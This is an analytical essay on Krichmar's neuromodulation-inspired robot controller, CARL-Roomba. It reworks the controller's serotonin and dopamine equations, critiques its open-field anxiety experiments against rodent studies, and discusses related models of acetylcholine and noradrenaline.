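Krichmar doesn't specify which of the frontal units' connections belong in Equation 2 and which in Equation 3, so anyone rebuilding the robot has to decide. If dopamine and serotonin also reached these units through Equation 2, at the full weight of 5 and with no gate, the units would keep crossing the threshold for a new action when nothing had happened. Krichmar was aiming for four or five new actions a minute, so the modulators' input presumably comes through Equation 3 alone. If the +1 and −1 connections between frontal units both belong in Equation 2, they cancel there, leaving only the gated inhibition.

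A related program gives this reading some support. Muhammad (2014), in *Neuromodulation Based Control of Autonomous Robots on a Cloud Computing Platform*, wrote a C++ version of the 2012 controller for another robot, the TurtleBot. In this version, dopamine and serotonin excite the behavioural units only during an event, and in proportion to the activity of an ACh/NA unit.

### Equation 4: getting used to an event

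The connection from each event to its ACh/NA unit changes as the robot runs. In each cycle, the program updates the weight w in one of two ways:

- If the event is happening, w ← 0.25w.
- If it isn't, w ← w + (1 − w)/25.

An event cuts its own weight to a quarter, and the weight then gradually returns towards 1. The 25 in the second line is a time constant, so in each cycle without the event, the weight recovers one twenty-fifth of its remaining distance from 1.

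Suppose the bumper is pressed against a wall for several cycles. The bump's ACh/NA unit has an activity of about 0.99 in the first cycle, 0.92 in the second, 0.56 in the third and 0.11 in the fourth. The activity falls more slowly than the weight because the unit keeps half of its previous activity each cycle. From the fourth cycle on, the gate is practically shut and the robot continues what it was doing. After a one-cycle bump, it takes about ten cycles without a bump before another one would raise the unit's activity above 0.5.

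Habituation affects only the filter. The bump still excites dopamine and serotonin at the fixed weight of 0.5 for as long as it lasts, but this has almost no effect on the robot's behavior while the gate is shut.

### Equation 5: a level that outlasts the event

The tonic levels of dopamine and serotonin change by a rule of the same form:

- If the relevant ACh/NA unit is above 0.5, tonic ← 1.25 × tonic.
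- If it isn't, tonic ← tonic + (1 − tonic)/τ.

The relevant units are presumably the ones for events that excite the modulator, so object and bump for dopamine, and light and bump for serotonin. Krichmar calls an event that gets through the filter "salient". Each cycle with a salient event raises the modulator's level by a quarter.

An ACh/NA unit can't stay above 0.5 without a current event, because its baseline is −0.5 and the most it can carry over from the previous cycle is just under +0.5, which leaves its input negative. A one-cycle event therefore gives exactly one rise. The ten-second flash in the experiments covers about ten cycles, but the filter passes only the first three, so the whole flash multiplies tonic serotonin by 1.25³, or about 1.95.

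After the event, the level returns to 1 at a speed that depends on the time constant τ. Krichmar relates τ to re-uptake, the process by which neurons take a released transmitter back in. A larger τ corresponds to slower re-uptake and a longer-lasting effect. If the level starts at T₀ and no salient event follows, then after k cycles it is

1 + (T₀ − 1)(1 − 1/τ)^k

With τ = 50, a level of 2 falls to about 1.09 after 120 cycles. With τ = 150, it falls to about 1.45. The excess over 1 halves in about 34 cycles when τ is 50 and about 104 when τ is 150. Krichmar changes only τ to make a robot with "high" or "low" serotonin or dopamine. The weights, the starting levels and the size of each rise stay the same.

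### Choosing what to do

At the end of each cycle, after updating the activities and weights, the program finds the most active frontal unit. If that unit's activity is above 0.67, its routine becomes the new behavioural state. Otherwise the current state continues. If modulator input reaches the frontal units only through the gate, they idle at an activity of roughly 0.3 and can't reach 0.67 without a recent event. The robot can therefore follow a wall for a long time when no event occurs, even if its serotonin falls.

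The example below combines the equations to show how the parts interact when the light comes on for a single cycle and tonic serotonin is at its starting value of 2. It fixes the frontal units' random baseline at its average of −0.5 and now includes the frontal inhibition.

| Cycle | Light | Light's ACh/NA unit | Serotonin | Dopamine | Wall follow, find home | Open field, explore object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
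| 0 | Off | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1 | On | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 2 | Off | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Off | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Before the flash, serotonin is at 0.67 rather than 0.88 because the frontal units inhibit it slightly even when idle. The flash raises it to 0.85 and opens the gate. One cycle later, the wall-follow and find-home units are both close to 1, which is over the threshold, and random differences in their baselines determine which routine the robot starts. These units also push serotonin down to 0.27, although its tonic level has just risen from 2 to 2.5. By cycle 3 their activity has dropped, serotonin has recovered and no unit is over 0.67, so the new routine keeps running.

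The same calculation for an object event shows the effect of the tonic level. If the laser detects an object when tonic serotonin is 2 and tonic dopamine is 1, dopamine rises only to 0.18, while serotonin stays at 0.67. The gate opens and the cautious pair of frontal units reaches 0.98. The robot therefore follows a wall or looks for its dock, even though it has seen something "worth a risk".

If both tonic levels are 1, the same object raises dopamine to 0.34, compared with 0.23 for serotonin. With an average baseline, the open-field and explore-object units reach about 0.68, which is barely enough to trigger a response, so whether the robot responds depends on the random part of the baseline. A light under the same conditions would raise the cautious pair to about 0.86, so the controller responds more reliably to threats than to opportunities even when the tonic levels are equal.

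When tonic dopamine is 1, an object leaves dopamine more active than serotonin only if tonic serotonin is below roughly 1.2. Tonic serotonin takes about 80 quiet cycles to fall from 2 to 1.2 if τ is 50, and about 240 if τ is 150. Krichmar's trials last about 240 seconds, so a robot with the longer time constant would spend nearly a whole trial in the range where an object makes it retreat, unless its dopamine level had also risen.

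### Two consequences of the tonic rule

Without a salient event, Equation 5 moves the tonic level towards 1. For the "low serotonin" robot, Krichmar sets τ to 1, so the second line of the rule becomes tonic + (1 − tonic), which equals 1, and any rise lasts a single cycle. Krichmar writes that this "drastically reduced" the tonic level, which is fair compared with the start of an ordinary trial or the period just after a flash, when the level is around 2. But the serotonin unit still has a resting activity of 0.5, before frontal inhibition, and still inhibits dopamine. An ordinary robot is in nearly the same condition after 120 cycles without a salient event, when its tonic level is 1.09.

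So the low-serotonin robot is better described as one whose serotonin level doesn't carry over from one time step to the next. The same is true of dopamine in the low-dopamine robot, where the dopamine time constant is 1. To model an actual shortage, one could make the level return to 0 instead of 1. The serotonin unit's resting activity would then be about 0.12, and it would restrain dopamine much less.

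The rule as printed also has no ceiling. Each salient event multiplies the level by 1.25, and the level grows without limit if events keep coming too quickly for the decay between them to undo the multiplication. This happens when there are 11 or fewer quiet cycles between events with τ = 50, or 33 or fewer with τ = 150.

For example, if a salient event follows every 30 quiet cycles and tonic serotonin starts at 2, then with τ = 50 the level drifts down until it swings between about 1.4 and 1.8. With τ = 150, it is at about 3.7 after seven rounds, or a little over three and a half minutes, and is still rising. The serotonin unit's activity can't go above 1, but at a tonic level of 4 it would stay at 0.88 even with both of the unit's frontal inputs fully active, so frontal inhibition would have lost most of its ability to reduce it. With τ = 150, the tonic level would need about 270 quiet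 cycles to fall from 4 to 1.5, which is longer than a trial.

The attentional filter offers some protection against runaway growth. If a single sensor produces one-cycle events at regular intervals, Equation 4 keeps letting them through only if at least 14 quiet cycles separate them. When they are closer together, each event lowers the weight again before it has fully recovered. With τ = 50, runaway growth needs a shorter gap, so a regular series from one sensor can't cause it. Lights and bumps together could, since both raise serotonin. With τ = 150, bumps alone would be enough. The risk is therefore greatest in the high-serotonin and high-dopamine robots.

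Krichmar doesn't mention a maximum in his article, but the Matlab program he released with it may well have one. Muhammad's C++ version of the earlier controller applies the same two-part rule in a short function that also sets a maximum value of 2 for the connections from events to dopamine and serotonin, and 1 for those from events to the ACh/NA units. That version has no tonic levels, so it doesn't show whether Krichmar capped them. But if he used a similar function for Equation 5, the levels in his experiments probably had a maximum too.

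A ceiling of 2, for example, would make the flash less powerful but wouldn't change the basic effect of τ. Ninety quiet cycles after reaching that ceiling, tonic serotonin would be about 1.16 with τ = 50 and 1.55 with τ = 150, so the two robots would still be on opposite sides of the crossover at 1.2. Anyone trying to replicate the measured behaviour closely would still need to know the actual ceiling.

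### What the designer fixed and what changes in a run

Krichmar set nearly all of the controller's distinctive features before the robot moved. He decided that an object is attractive and a light is threatening, wrote or borrowed the four routines, and paired each modulator with two of them. He ran preliminary simulations to find weights that kept the network stable and let a burst of dopamine or serotonin drive the choice of action. He also chose the rise of 1.25 and the control value of τ based on the expected number of events in a four-minute run, so that a salient event would have a long-lasting effect. Lasting caution after a flash was therefore one of the aims of the tuning, so it is not a surprising result.

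Muhammad's TurtleBot shows how much depends on the assigned meanings. It can run in a "risk aversive" or a "risk taking" mode, which differ by one connection. A bump excites serotonin in the risk-aversive mode and dopamine in the risk-taking mode.

The activities of the twelve units change from cycle to cycle. Only five numbers in the network retain any effect of what happened more than a few seconds earlier: the three weights from events to ACh/NA units and the two tonic levels. All five return to 1 when no events occur. With both tonic time constants at 50, ten minutes without an event would erase almost all effects of the robot's past from them. The current routine can also reflect earlier events, because it continues until something replaces it.

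Apart from habituation and these drifting levels, the robot doesn't learn. After a long enough pause, a hundredth flash has the same effect as the first, even if no harm has ever followed. The robot can't learn to associate a corner of the pen with the light, or discover that the object in the middle is worthless. Krichmar points out that the model lacks the kind of learning needed for conditioning or for calculating expected rewards. He suggests adding temporal-difference learning and testing the robot on a task in which the rewards switch places partway through, so that it has to give up a learned preference.

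## The open-field experiment with CARL-Roomba

The open-field test is a common way to measure anxiety in rats and mice. An experimenter puts the animal in a bare, walled arena and records how much time it spends along the walls and in the middle. Researchers interpret staying at the walls as anxiety and entering the centre as exploration. Krichmar built a version of the test for CARL-Roomba and tested seven variants of the controller in it. Six differed from the intact controller by one time constant or one set of missing connections.

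### The pen, the flash and the score

The arena was 3.7 m² of floor enclosed by plywood walls. The charging dock in one corner served as the nest, and a cardboard column with a picture on it served as the novel object in the centre. The robot started each 240-second run at the dock, facing the centre, and the ten-second flash came about halfway through. Krichmar ran each variant five times with different random numbers, for a total of 35 runs.

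Krichmar used the flash of light to simulate a frightening event. Moving to an unfamiliar arena is presumably stressful in itself for a mouse, but he saw no easy way to give a robot that kind of history.

He divided each run into ten-second slices and calculated the share of each slice that the robot spent in its two "curious" routines (open field and explore object) and its two "anxious" ones (wall follow and find home). He then averaged the five runs twice, once aligned at the start of the run and once at the flash. The second average corrects for the timing of the light, which came on as early as 118 seconds in some runs and as late as 130 in others. In the first average, caution seems to rise just before the two-minute mark, as if the robot anticipated the flash.

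Rodent researchers score the test differently. The website BrainLabs reproduces the results of a 30-minute test by Heisler and colleagues (1998), who measured the time mice spent in the centre, the distance they covered there and the number of times they entered it. These measures depend on the animal's position, whereas Krichmar's score depends on which routine the controller has selected. The two kinds of score will often agree, but the random search in the find home routine can take the robot across the middle of the pen while it still counts as anxious.

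### Seven versions of one robot

| Version | What Krichmar changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Nothing (both τ = 50) | Stayed near the dock and walls for 50 seconds after the flash in all five runs; by 100 seconds, spent over half its time exploring |
| Slow serotonin decay | Serotonin τ = 150 | Stayed cautious to the end of the run |
| Fast serotonin decay | Serotonin τ = 1 | Some caution after the flash, then a quick return to exploring |
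| Slow dopamine decay | Dopamine τ = 150 | Reacted to the flash but explored more than the intact robot, sometimes during the flash or right after it |
| Fast dopamine decay | Dopamine τ = 1 | Mostly cautious, though an object sometimes led to exploring |
| Cut from mPFC to serotonin | Removed the inhibition | Cautious almost throughout; never recovered from the flash |
| Cut from OFC to dopamine | Removed the inhibition | Mostly explored; ignored the flash in about half the runs |

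In Krichmar's example runs, a bump could have opposite effects. A bump 160 seconds into a run with fast serotonin decay sent the robot exploring, while one 200 seconds into a run with fast dopamine decay sent it looking for its dock.

Five runs per variant is very few. A robot with only a 55% chance of hiding after a flash would still hide in all five runs about one time in twenty. "About half" of five runs must mean two or three, which is compatible with a true rate almost anywhere between 10% and 90%. Krichmar gives averages and standard errors but no statistical tests. The runs also shared one body and one set of starting weights, so they are closer to testing one mouse five times than to testing five mice. Fifty runs of every variant would have taken about 23 hours of driving, which seems feasible for a robot.

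The largest difference, between slow and fast serotonin decay, is probably real anyway, because we would expect it from the equations. Smaller differences, such as how much bolder the robot gets when dopamine decays slowly, are much less certain.

### Where the animals agree with the robot

Krichmar compares the robot with rodents qualitatively, without fitting its scores to any animal's. He compares the intact robot mainly with the mice in a 2009 study by Fonio, Benjamini and Golani. Every mouse in that study first stayed near the nest, then made circuits along the edge of the arena, and only later crossed the centre. The same group found this sequence again when they gave mice a wire mesh to climb. Wexler, Benjamini and Golani (2018) report in *Vertical exploration and dimensional modularity in mice* that the animals started from the doorway and established a path around the edge, which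 they then used as a base for trips into the centre and up the mesh.

CARL-Roomba also went from cautious to bold, but it did not favor the nest first and then the walls. Its controller has no mechanism to produce that order, because serotonin excites the "find home" and "wall follow" behaviors equally.

The reason for the change is probably different too. The robot doesn't learn, so its environment can't become familiar to it, although Krichmar writes that it became "more familiar and comfortable" there. Its caution just fades with time. Moving a mouse and the robot to a new arena halfway through a run would test this. The mouse would presumably start again at the edge, while the robot would carry on as before.

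Krichmar compares the effects of slow serotonin decay to the behaviour of Heisler's mice, which lacked the serotonin receptor 5-HT1A. The mice spent less time in the centre and were less likely to approach a new object. Some 5-HT1A receptors sit on serotonin cells and reduce their firing, so Krichmar reasons that mice without them must have more serotonin.

This step is doubtful because Ramboz, Oosting and Amara (1998), in *Serotonin receptor 1A knockout*, found the same fear of open spaces in their own 5-HT1A mutants, but the animals' serotonin levels were normal. Their response to stress does seem abnormal, since three minutes of handling raised serotonin around the raphe cells in such mutants but not in normal mice. This partly supports the comparison, because the slow-decay robot also differs in how much serotonin remains after a stressful event.

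However, extra serotonin alone may not explain the mutants' anxiety. *Transcriptional dysregulation of 5-HT1A autoreceptors in mental illness* describes mice with 30% fewer of the self-restraining receptors. Their serotonin cells fired faster and released more serotonin, yet the mice were no more anxious than usual. The review suggests that the 5-HT1A receptors on the cells that receive serotonin may be responsible instead. The robot has only one kind of serotonin connection to its frontal units, so it can't represent this distinction.

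In another case, Krichmar cites an animal result backwards. He lists a study of a second receptor, 5-HT2A, among those in which altering serotonin receptors made mice more anxious. But according to NIH's *Receptor Knockout Yields an Adventurous Mouse* (2006), mice without this receptor were more willing to explore well-lit and open spaces, and they became as cautious as normal mice when researchers restored it in the cortex alone. This result fits his theory quite well. If serotonin promotes caution through this receptor, removing the receptor should make an animal bolder, as fast serotonin decay did with the robot.

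As a human example of low serotonin, Krichmar refers to acute tryptophan depletion, a dietary method that temporarily deprives the brain of the raw material for serotonin. He cites studies in which it made people less averse to harm and more willing to take risks. These studies match the robot experiment only loosely, because some used games with other people. One looked at reactions to unfairness and another at cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. One possible interpretation is that turning down an unfair offer and driving across a plywood pen both involve less fear of bad outcomes.

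Cocaine is the comparison for slow dopamine decay. It makes rats more active in the open field and more inclined to explore new objects. Cocaine raises dopamine, but it also raises serotonin and noradrenaline, so the rats' behavior isn't a clean test of a robot in which only dopamine changed.

### Where they disagree

Krichmar reports two animal results that contradict the robot's behavior. In the first, Blokland and colleagues found that rats given a tryptophan-depleting treatment became more anxious in the open field, whereas the robot with fast serotonin decay became bolder. Krichmar takes up an explanation from their discussion, that the treatment lowers serotonin by only about 40% in rats, compared with 80–90% in humans. He suggests that a robot with a moderate change in τ might resolve the difference.

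There is good evidence that the size of the reduction matters. Albert, Vahid-Ansari and Luckhart (2014), in *Serotonin-prefrontal cortical circuitry in anxiety and depression phenotypes*, compared many strains of genetically altered mice and found that anxiety does not rise steadily with serotonin. Mice with no serotonin in the brain were less anxious than normal, while mice with an 80% reduction were more anxious, as were several strains with unusually high serotonin activity. Similarly, in some older rat experiments, a 50–75% loss increased anxiety and a 90% loss had no effect.

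But the suggested robot experiment probably could not reproduce this pattern. In the controller, a slightly shorter τ leaves slightly less serotonin after each event, which makes the robot slightly bolder, and nothing reverses this effect in the middle of the range.

Albert and colleagues' model produces a reversal because serotonin acts on two kinds of cell in the prefrontal cortex. A little serotonin mainly quietens the inhibitory cells, so they suppress the cells that promote anxiety less. With no serotonin, the inhibitory cells stay active and anxiety falls. A robot could include such a circuit, but it would need at least one more unit and a different theory.

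The amount of serotonin may not explain Blokland's result either. *The effects of acute tryptophan depletion on affective behaviour* describes an experiment that compared two strains of rat. The treatment lowered the supply of tryptophan in the blood by about 60% in both, but only the Sprague-Dawley rats became more anxious. Serotonin in the hippocampus fell in the other strain, the Brown Norways, but not in the Sprague-Dawleys. The Sprague-Dawleys instead had lower serotonin turnover. This suggests that the amount stored and the amount released can change separately, but CARL-Roomba uses one number for both.

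The second contradiction concerns the frontal cortex. Lacroix and colleagues damaged the mPFC in rats and found no increase in anxiety in the open field, although the rats were more anxious in tests that involved learned fear. In CARL-Roomba's open-field test, the mPFC cut had one of the strongest effects of the experiment. Krichmar notes that his model lacks the kind of learning that conditioning needs, and suggests adding it to investigate the difference. The missing learning might explain why the robot can't show the effect on learned fear, but it doesn't explain why the robot and the rats differed in the open field.

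The two operations also differed. Lacroix's team damaged the brain area itself, whereas Krichmar removed only its connections to serotonin, so the rat result doesn't directly refute the proposed connection. The mPFC units in his robot kept working, and these units select wall follow and find home. Removing them would have been the proper counterpart to the rat lesions. But the robot would then have had no way to start either cautious routine and could hardly have become more "anxious", so it too would probably have behaved unlike the rats.

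An experiment by Amat and colleagues, which Krichmar also cites, better supports the connection itself. Rats normally cope better with tail shocks they can control, and this depends on the mPFC inhibiting the raphe's serotonin cells. When the researchers inactivated the mPFC, the benefit disappeared.

### The transporter gene

Krichmar also compares slow serotonin decay to a human gene variant. The serotonin transporter is the protein that takes released serotonin back into the cell. A stretch of DNA near the transporter's gene, called 5-HTTLPR, affects how much transporter a cell makes, and it comes in a short and a long version. The short version is associated with less transporter and slower re-uptake, which corresponds to a larger τ in the robot. In 2013 it was natural to see the robot that never recovered from the flash as a model of people with the short version.

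*Depression research* summarises the study of 847 New Zealanders that made the variant famous. In that study, people with a short copy were more likely to become depressed after stressful events such as losing a job or getting divorced. Many groups tried to replicate this finding. In 2015, *5-HTTLPR and use of antidepressants after colorectal cancer* reported that more than 80 studies and four meta-analyses had not produced a consensus, although the two most recent meta-analyses supported the finding.

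Larger studies have since weakened the original finding. *HTR1A, TPH2, and 5-HTTLPR Polymorphisms and Their Impact* describes two meta-analyses from the same year that reached opposite conclusions. Bleys and colleagues, working from published results, found the interaction between gene and stress to be robust. Culverhouse and colleagues, who combined data on tens of thousands of people, found no evidence of a strong one. The second approach deserves more weight because it is less vulnerable to journals' tendency to publish positive results. An effect as large as the original one now looks unlikely, though a small effect, or one that appears only in some circumstances, remains possible.

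These studies measured depression, while Krichmar cites the variant mainly for social anxiety and the amygdala's response to threats, so they don't directly test the link he had in mind. They still make the variant poor evidence for the robot. One later meta-analysis suggests that people with the short version are at higher risk of depression but also better at recovering from it, whereas the slow-decay robot never recovered.

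Mice without the serotonin transporter make a better comparison, because they are the nearest thing to Krichmar's manipulation in a living animal. BrainLabs' *Serotonin transporter knockout mouse* shows that they enter the centre of an open field less often than normal mice and spend less time there, which agrees with his result. Mice with one working copy of the gene fall in between.

Even so, slow re-uptake may not be what makes these mice anxious as adults. Albert and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice whose transporter was blocked only in the first weeks of life were still anxious as adults, when it was working normally. SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, also block this transporter, yet doctors prescribe them to adults to treat anxiety. In the robot, by contrast, τ = 150 should cause caution whenever it applies.

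### What the wiring had already settled

Krichmar connected the light to the two cautious routines through simulated serotonin, so the robot's move to the wall after a flash confirms only that the program works. It is not evidence that serotonin has this effect in an animal, because the robot would have done the same if the theory were false. The same limitation applies to one of Krichmar's main conclusions, that high serotonin leads to withdrawn behaviour.

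The robot's recovery time is more interesting because no line of the program specifies it, though it is fairly easy to predict. If nothing else happens, tonic serotonin has dropped from 2 to about 1.09 when the light comes on, and the flash raises it to about 2.1. Without further events, it then takes about 86 seconds to drop below 1.2, the point at which an object can start a curious routine. That would be about 210 seconds into the run, which is when the robot in Krichmar's example drove out to the centre.

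The close agreement is partly luck, since the calculation ignores bumps, which also raise serotonin. But it suggests that the time course comes mostly from τ, which Krichmar had chosen to suit a four-minute run, so the test in the pen can't be used to predict how long a mouse should take. The test did show that the recovery still happens with noisy sensors and that an object has to appear at the right time to trigger it.

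The difference between the two cuts' effects is probably the most informative result. Although the cuts mirror each other, one almost eliminated exploration, while the other left the robot responding to the flash about half the time. Krichmar suggests that this may be because serotonin inhibits dopamine but not the reverse.

The equations support him. With both tonic levels at 1, an object leaves serotonin at 0.50 and dopamine at 0.23 after the mPFC cut, so the robot stays cautious. After the OFC cut, a light leaves serotonin at 0.45 and dopamine at 0.29, so the robot can still become fearful. The asymmetry depends on the connection from serotonin to dopamine. Without it, serotonin would be at 0.50 and dopamine at 0.45 after the mPFC cut, and serotonin at 0.45 and dopamine at 0.50 after the OFC cut.

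One can therefore derive this consequence of the theory on paper, but it isn't obvious from a diagram. It also bears on whether the inhibition between the two systems runs in one direction or both, which anatomists have not settled, according to Krichmar. If the inhibition runs mainly from serotonin to dopamine, cutting the two frontal pathways in rats should also have unequal effects, which someone could test.

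By the same arithmetic, the mPFC cut may have made the robot "anxious" all the time, rather than unable to recover from stress. In his view, the robot stayed anxious because nothing signalled to the serotonin system that the stressful event was over. But the cut also removes the restraint that idle frontal units place on serotonin. This raises serotonin's resting activity from about 0.23 to 0.50, which is enough to keep the robot cautious whether or not there has been a flash.

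### The level before the flash

Slow serotonin decay raises a similar problem, because τ also determines how much of the starting serotonin is left when the light comes on. With no other events, about 1.45 is left in the slow-decay robot and 1.09 in the intact one. The flash multiplies what is left, so it would raise serotonin to about 2.8 in the slow-decay robot and 2.1 in the intact one.

So the variants differ before the stressful event as well as after it. In the example run with slow decay, the robot spent almost all four minutes following walls or looking for its dock. Krichmar says it never recovered from the flash, but it had hardly explored before the flash either.

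Slow decay alone would probably have prevented recovery. If the robot's serotonin had been at 1.09 when the light came on, it would still have been around 1.5 at the end of the run, well above 1.2. This is only a calculation, however, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects. Krichmar could have separated them by starting serotonin at 1, or by changing τ only when the light came on. Runs with no flash would also have helped, both here and with the mPFC cut.

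Dopamine starts at its baseline of 1, so changing its time constant has no effect until the robot detects an object or a bump. This may partly explain why slow dopamine decay changed the robot's behaviour less than slow serotonin decay did. Krichmar interprets the difference as a prediction that the "anxious" system keeps the "curious" one in check. It could also come from the initial levels, which favoured serotonin.

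### What a complete model brings into the open

Lifelike behaviour doesn't require a complex mechanism. Chen and colleagues recall the "tortoises" that Grey Walter built in the 1940s, which had a light sensor, a collision switch and a simple analogue circuit. The robots steered towards light, backed away from obstacles and returned to a lit hutch when their batteries ran low, and their behaviour looked natural. Relatedly, Krichmar and Hwu say that brains often have several different structures that can produce the same result.

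In earlier models, Krichmar's group had found that behaviour can swing between approach and withdrawal without direct inhibition between serotonin and dopamine, because the environment often puts rewards and costs in conflict. The intact robot's success in the 2013 experiment is therefore weak evidence that this inhibition is needed. A variant without it would have shown what it contributes, but none of the seven variants leaves it out.

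A better defence of the work is that it exposed gaps in a written theory. A review by Jasinska and colleagues proposed that the mPFC reduces serotonin activity after a stressful event. To put this idea into a robot, Krichmar had to decide what counts as stressful, how long serotonin stays high, how the robot should respond to a bump that could be good or bad, and when the mPFC should treat an event as over.

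His answer to the last of these was that the frontal units inhibit serotonin as soon as they become active, before the robot has reached a wall or its dock. In Amat's rats, the mPFC mattered when the animal had control over the shock. These are different hypotheses about what the mPFC responds to. A version of CARL-Roomba that inhibited serotonin only after it had docked would be a simple way to compare them.

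Krichmar also had to raise serotonin by hand at the start of every run to make the robot begin cautiously, as a mouse does. A mouse is presumably cautious at first because it recognises that the place is new, but the controller has no part that could recognise a new place.

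## Acetylcholine and noradrenaline as filters and measures of uncertainty

Three of CARL-Roomba's twelve units represent acetylcholine and noradrenaline together, and they serve only to let a new event through and damp it when it repeats. In other models from Krichmar's group, the two chemicals have separate roles in tracking how far an agent can trust its predictions. People call both filtering and this tracking "attention", but a machine can have either without the other.

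### Frequent events and failed predictions

Suppose an arrow lights up once a minute, pointing left or right, and a robot finds a battery on the side it points to 80% of the time. Then the rule reverses without warning, and the battery is on the opposite side 80% of the time.

A filter like CARL-Roomba's responds to how often an event occurs. The arrow looks the same after the reversal and lights up just as often, so the filter responds to it as before. To notice the change, the robot has to compare its predictions with what it finds. It also can't treat every failure as a sign of change, because this arrow normally fails one time in five.

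Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty, neuromodulation, and attention* (2005) that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, which is the known unreliability of a cue, and that noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, which is evidence that the situation itself has changed. In Doya's scheme, acetylcholine sets the learning rate and noradrenaline sets β, but the scheme does not specify what either chemical measures.

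An example shows why an agent needs both quantities. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% probability that the arrow has reversed. A failure is four times as likely if it has (80% against 20%), so each failure multiplies the odds of a reversal by four. The probability is then about 4% after one failure, 14% after two in a row, 39% after three and 72% after four. A failure is stronger evidence of a reversal when the cue has been more reliable, so if the arrow had been right 99% of the time, a single failure would have raised the probability to 50%.

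*Simulation of cholinergic and noradrenergic modulation of behavior in uncertain environments* (Avery, Nitz and colleagues, 2012) describes the task that Yu and Dayan simulated. On each trial, the agent sees five arrows of different colours, and only one colour predicts where a target will appear. For example, blue might be right 85% of the time until red becomes the useful colour. The simulated acetylcholine level tracks how often the useful arrow is wrong, and the noradrenaline level rises when the useful colour changes.

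Some human evidence supports the noradrenaline half of the theory. Avery and Krichmar review experiments in which people's pupils widened when a task changed unexpectedly, and pupil size correlated with how fast people updated their beliefs. Pupil size correlates strongly with activity in the locus coeruleus, the source of noradrenaline, but it is an indirect measure.

The function of a noradrenaline burst is also unclear. In the "network reset" theory, a burst reorganises activity across the brain so that the animal can change its behaviour. The rival "adaptive gain" theory links bursts to concentration and a high background level to exploration. The models below mostly follow the reset theory.

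### A robot with a broken filter

Krichmar's 2012 algorithm, the predecessor of the CARL-Roomba controller, used acetylcholine and noradrenaline only as a filter. It was a general method for action selection, or deciding which of a robot's routines should run. Krichmar argued that, unlike animals, behaviour-based robots neither learned nor adapted to change, probabilistic controllers needed an accurate model of the robot's sensors and motors, and robots trained by reinforcement learning were driven by expected reward and did not deal with attention, novelty or risk.

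His algorithm became more sensitive to its sensors when something rare happened and responded less and less to uninteresting events. To test the filter, he impaired the acetylcholine and noradrenaline part of the algorithm. The robot could no longer filter out noise and, in Krichmar's words, "responded to any incoming sensory event".

The equations of the 2013 controller suggest that if the filter never habituated to a bump, a robot pressed against a wall would keep its gate open for as long as the contact lasted. With serotonin high, the robot would choose again about once a second, more or less at random, between following the wall and looking for its dock.

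Impairing the filter must have meant something like this, because silencing the three units in the 2013 version would keep the gate shut, and the robot would hardly respond to anything. The impaired robot instead paid attention to too much, which makes the comparison with animals awkward. Krichmar cites evidence that removing acetylcholine's connections to the cortex makes it harder for an animal to increase its attention.

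In experiments by Andrea Chiba, Mark Baxter and colleagues, rats needed the acetylcholine pathway from the basal forebrain to the cortex and amygdala to increase attention to a relevant cue. They needed a separate acetylcholine pathway, to the hippocampus and part of the frontal cortex, to reduce attention to an irrelevant cue. A robot that can't ignore a repeated bump resembles an animal without the second pathway.

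### A car that looks for food

Oros and Krichmar (2012), in *Neuromodulation, Attention and Localization Using a Novel Android Robotic Platform*, implemented both pathways on a remote-controlled car. An Android phone mounted on the car ran the simulated nervous system and supplied its GPS position and compass heading, while four infrared sensors detected obstacles. The car drove around an open grass field with two circular "locations", defined only by GPS coordinates, which had radii of 5 metres and centres 15 metres apart.

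One location contained virtual food. The car's energy level, a number between 0 and 1, fell over time and rose while the car was at the food. There was enough food for three visits, after which the experimenters moved it to the other location, a design psychologists call a reversal task.

For each location, the controller has one unit that raises attention to it and one that lowers it. An energy shortage excites the first kind, and being at a location excites the second. One acetylcholine unit amplifies the inputs to the attention-raising units. A second acetylcholine unit gates the attention-lowering units, which can inhibit the car's choice of a location only when the gate is open.

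The car learns to ignore a location by changing the weight w from the unit for being there to the unit that lowers attention to it:

Δw = DA × s₂ × 0.8(0.01 − w) + 0.1 × s₁ × s₂

Here s₁ is the activity of the sending unit and s₂ that of the receiving unit. The dopamine signal, DA, is 5 × (food − energy), or 0 if that is negative. "Food" is 1 at a location with food and 0 elsewhere.

At an empty location, DA is 0, so only the second term applies. The weight then grows by up to 0.1 per step, and the car learns to ignore the place. When the car finds food, the first term pulls the weight back towards 0.01. If the car arrives with an energy level of 0.9, DA is 0.5. A weight of 0.5 then falls by about 0.1 in one step when both units are fully active. A hungrier car unlearns faster because its dopamine signal is stronger.

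The weight that attracts the car to a location grows quickly when dopamine is present. Otherwise, the amount by which it exceeds its starting value shrinks by only 0.1% per step.

The car found both locations in all ten trials despite the phone's inaccurate GPS. A trial took 8.5 minutes on average. The car emptied the first location in 3.1 minutes and kept returning there for about two minutes before it started exploring again. It then found the food at the second location and emptied that in 3.3 minutes.

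Oros and Krichmar point out that rats and monkeys also persist after a reversal. The car persists because, under its learning rules, the attraction to the old location fades slowly and no part of the controller reacts to missing food. DA is 0 at an empty location even if the car has found food there before, whereas the prediction error δ would turn negative. Almost any machine that forgets slowly would persist in this way, so the likeness to animals is weak evidence for the acetylcholine pathways. Disabling one pathway at a time would have been a better test, but all ten trials used the intact controller.

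The group's earlier computer simulation of the two pathways also included noradrenaline. The simplified version in the car left it out, so the car had no signal that could clear the old association once that association stopped working.

### Getting used to things at two speeds

Yu and Dayan's agent calculates probabilities to track the two kinds of uncertainty. Avery and colleagues built a simulation to show how neurons could track them without such calculations. They based it on the flashing-light task that the San Diego group used with its rats.

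The simulated agent stands in a ring of 36 lights, one of which flashes every ten seconds. The agent is more likely to respond correctly if its head already points towards the light. The flashes scatter around an average position, which stays the same for half an hour and then jumps. The scatter also changes at each jump, with a standard deviation of 1° in the first half hour, 40° (about four lights to either side) in the second, 10° in the third and 1° again in the fourth. The scatter represents expected uncertainty, and the jumps represent unexpected uncertainty.

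A group of frontal neurons learns where the lights tend to appear and excites both the acetylcholine and the noradrenaline neurons. Both sets of connections weaken with use, but the ones to the acetylcholine neurons change 20 times faster, so acetylcholine responds to small differences from flash to flash, while noradrenaline responds mainly when the whole pattern moves. CARL-Roomba's filter also uses a connection that weakens with use, but this simulation measures uncertainty with separate connections for each light position, which change at two different speeds.

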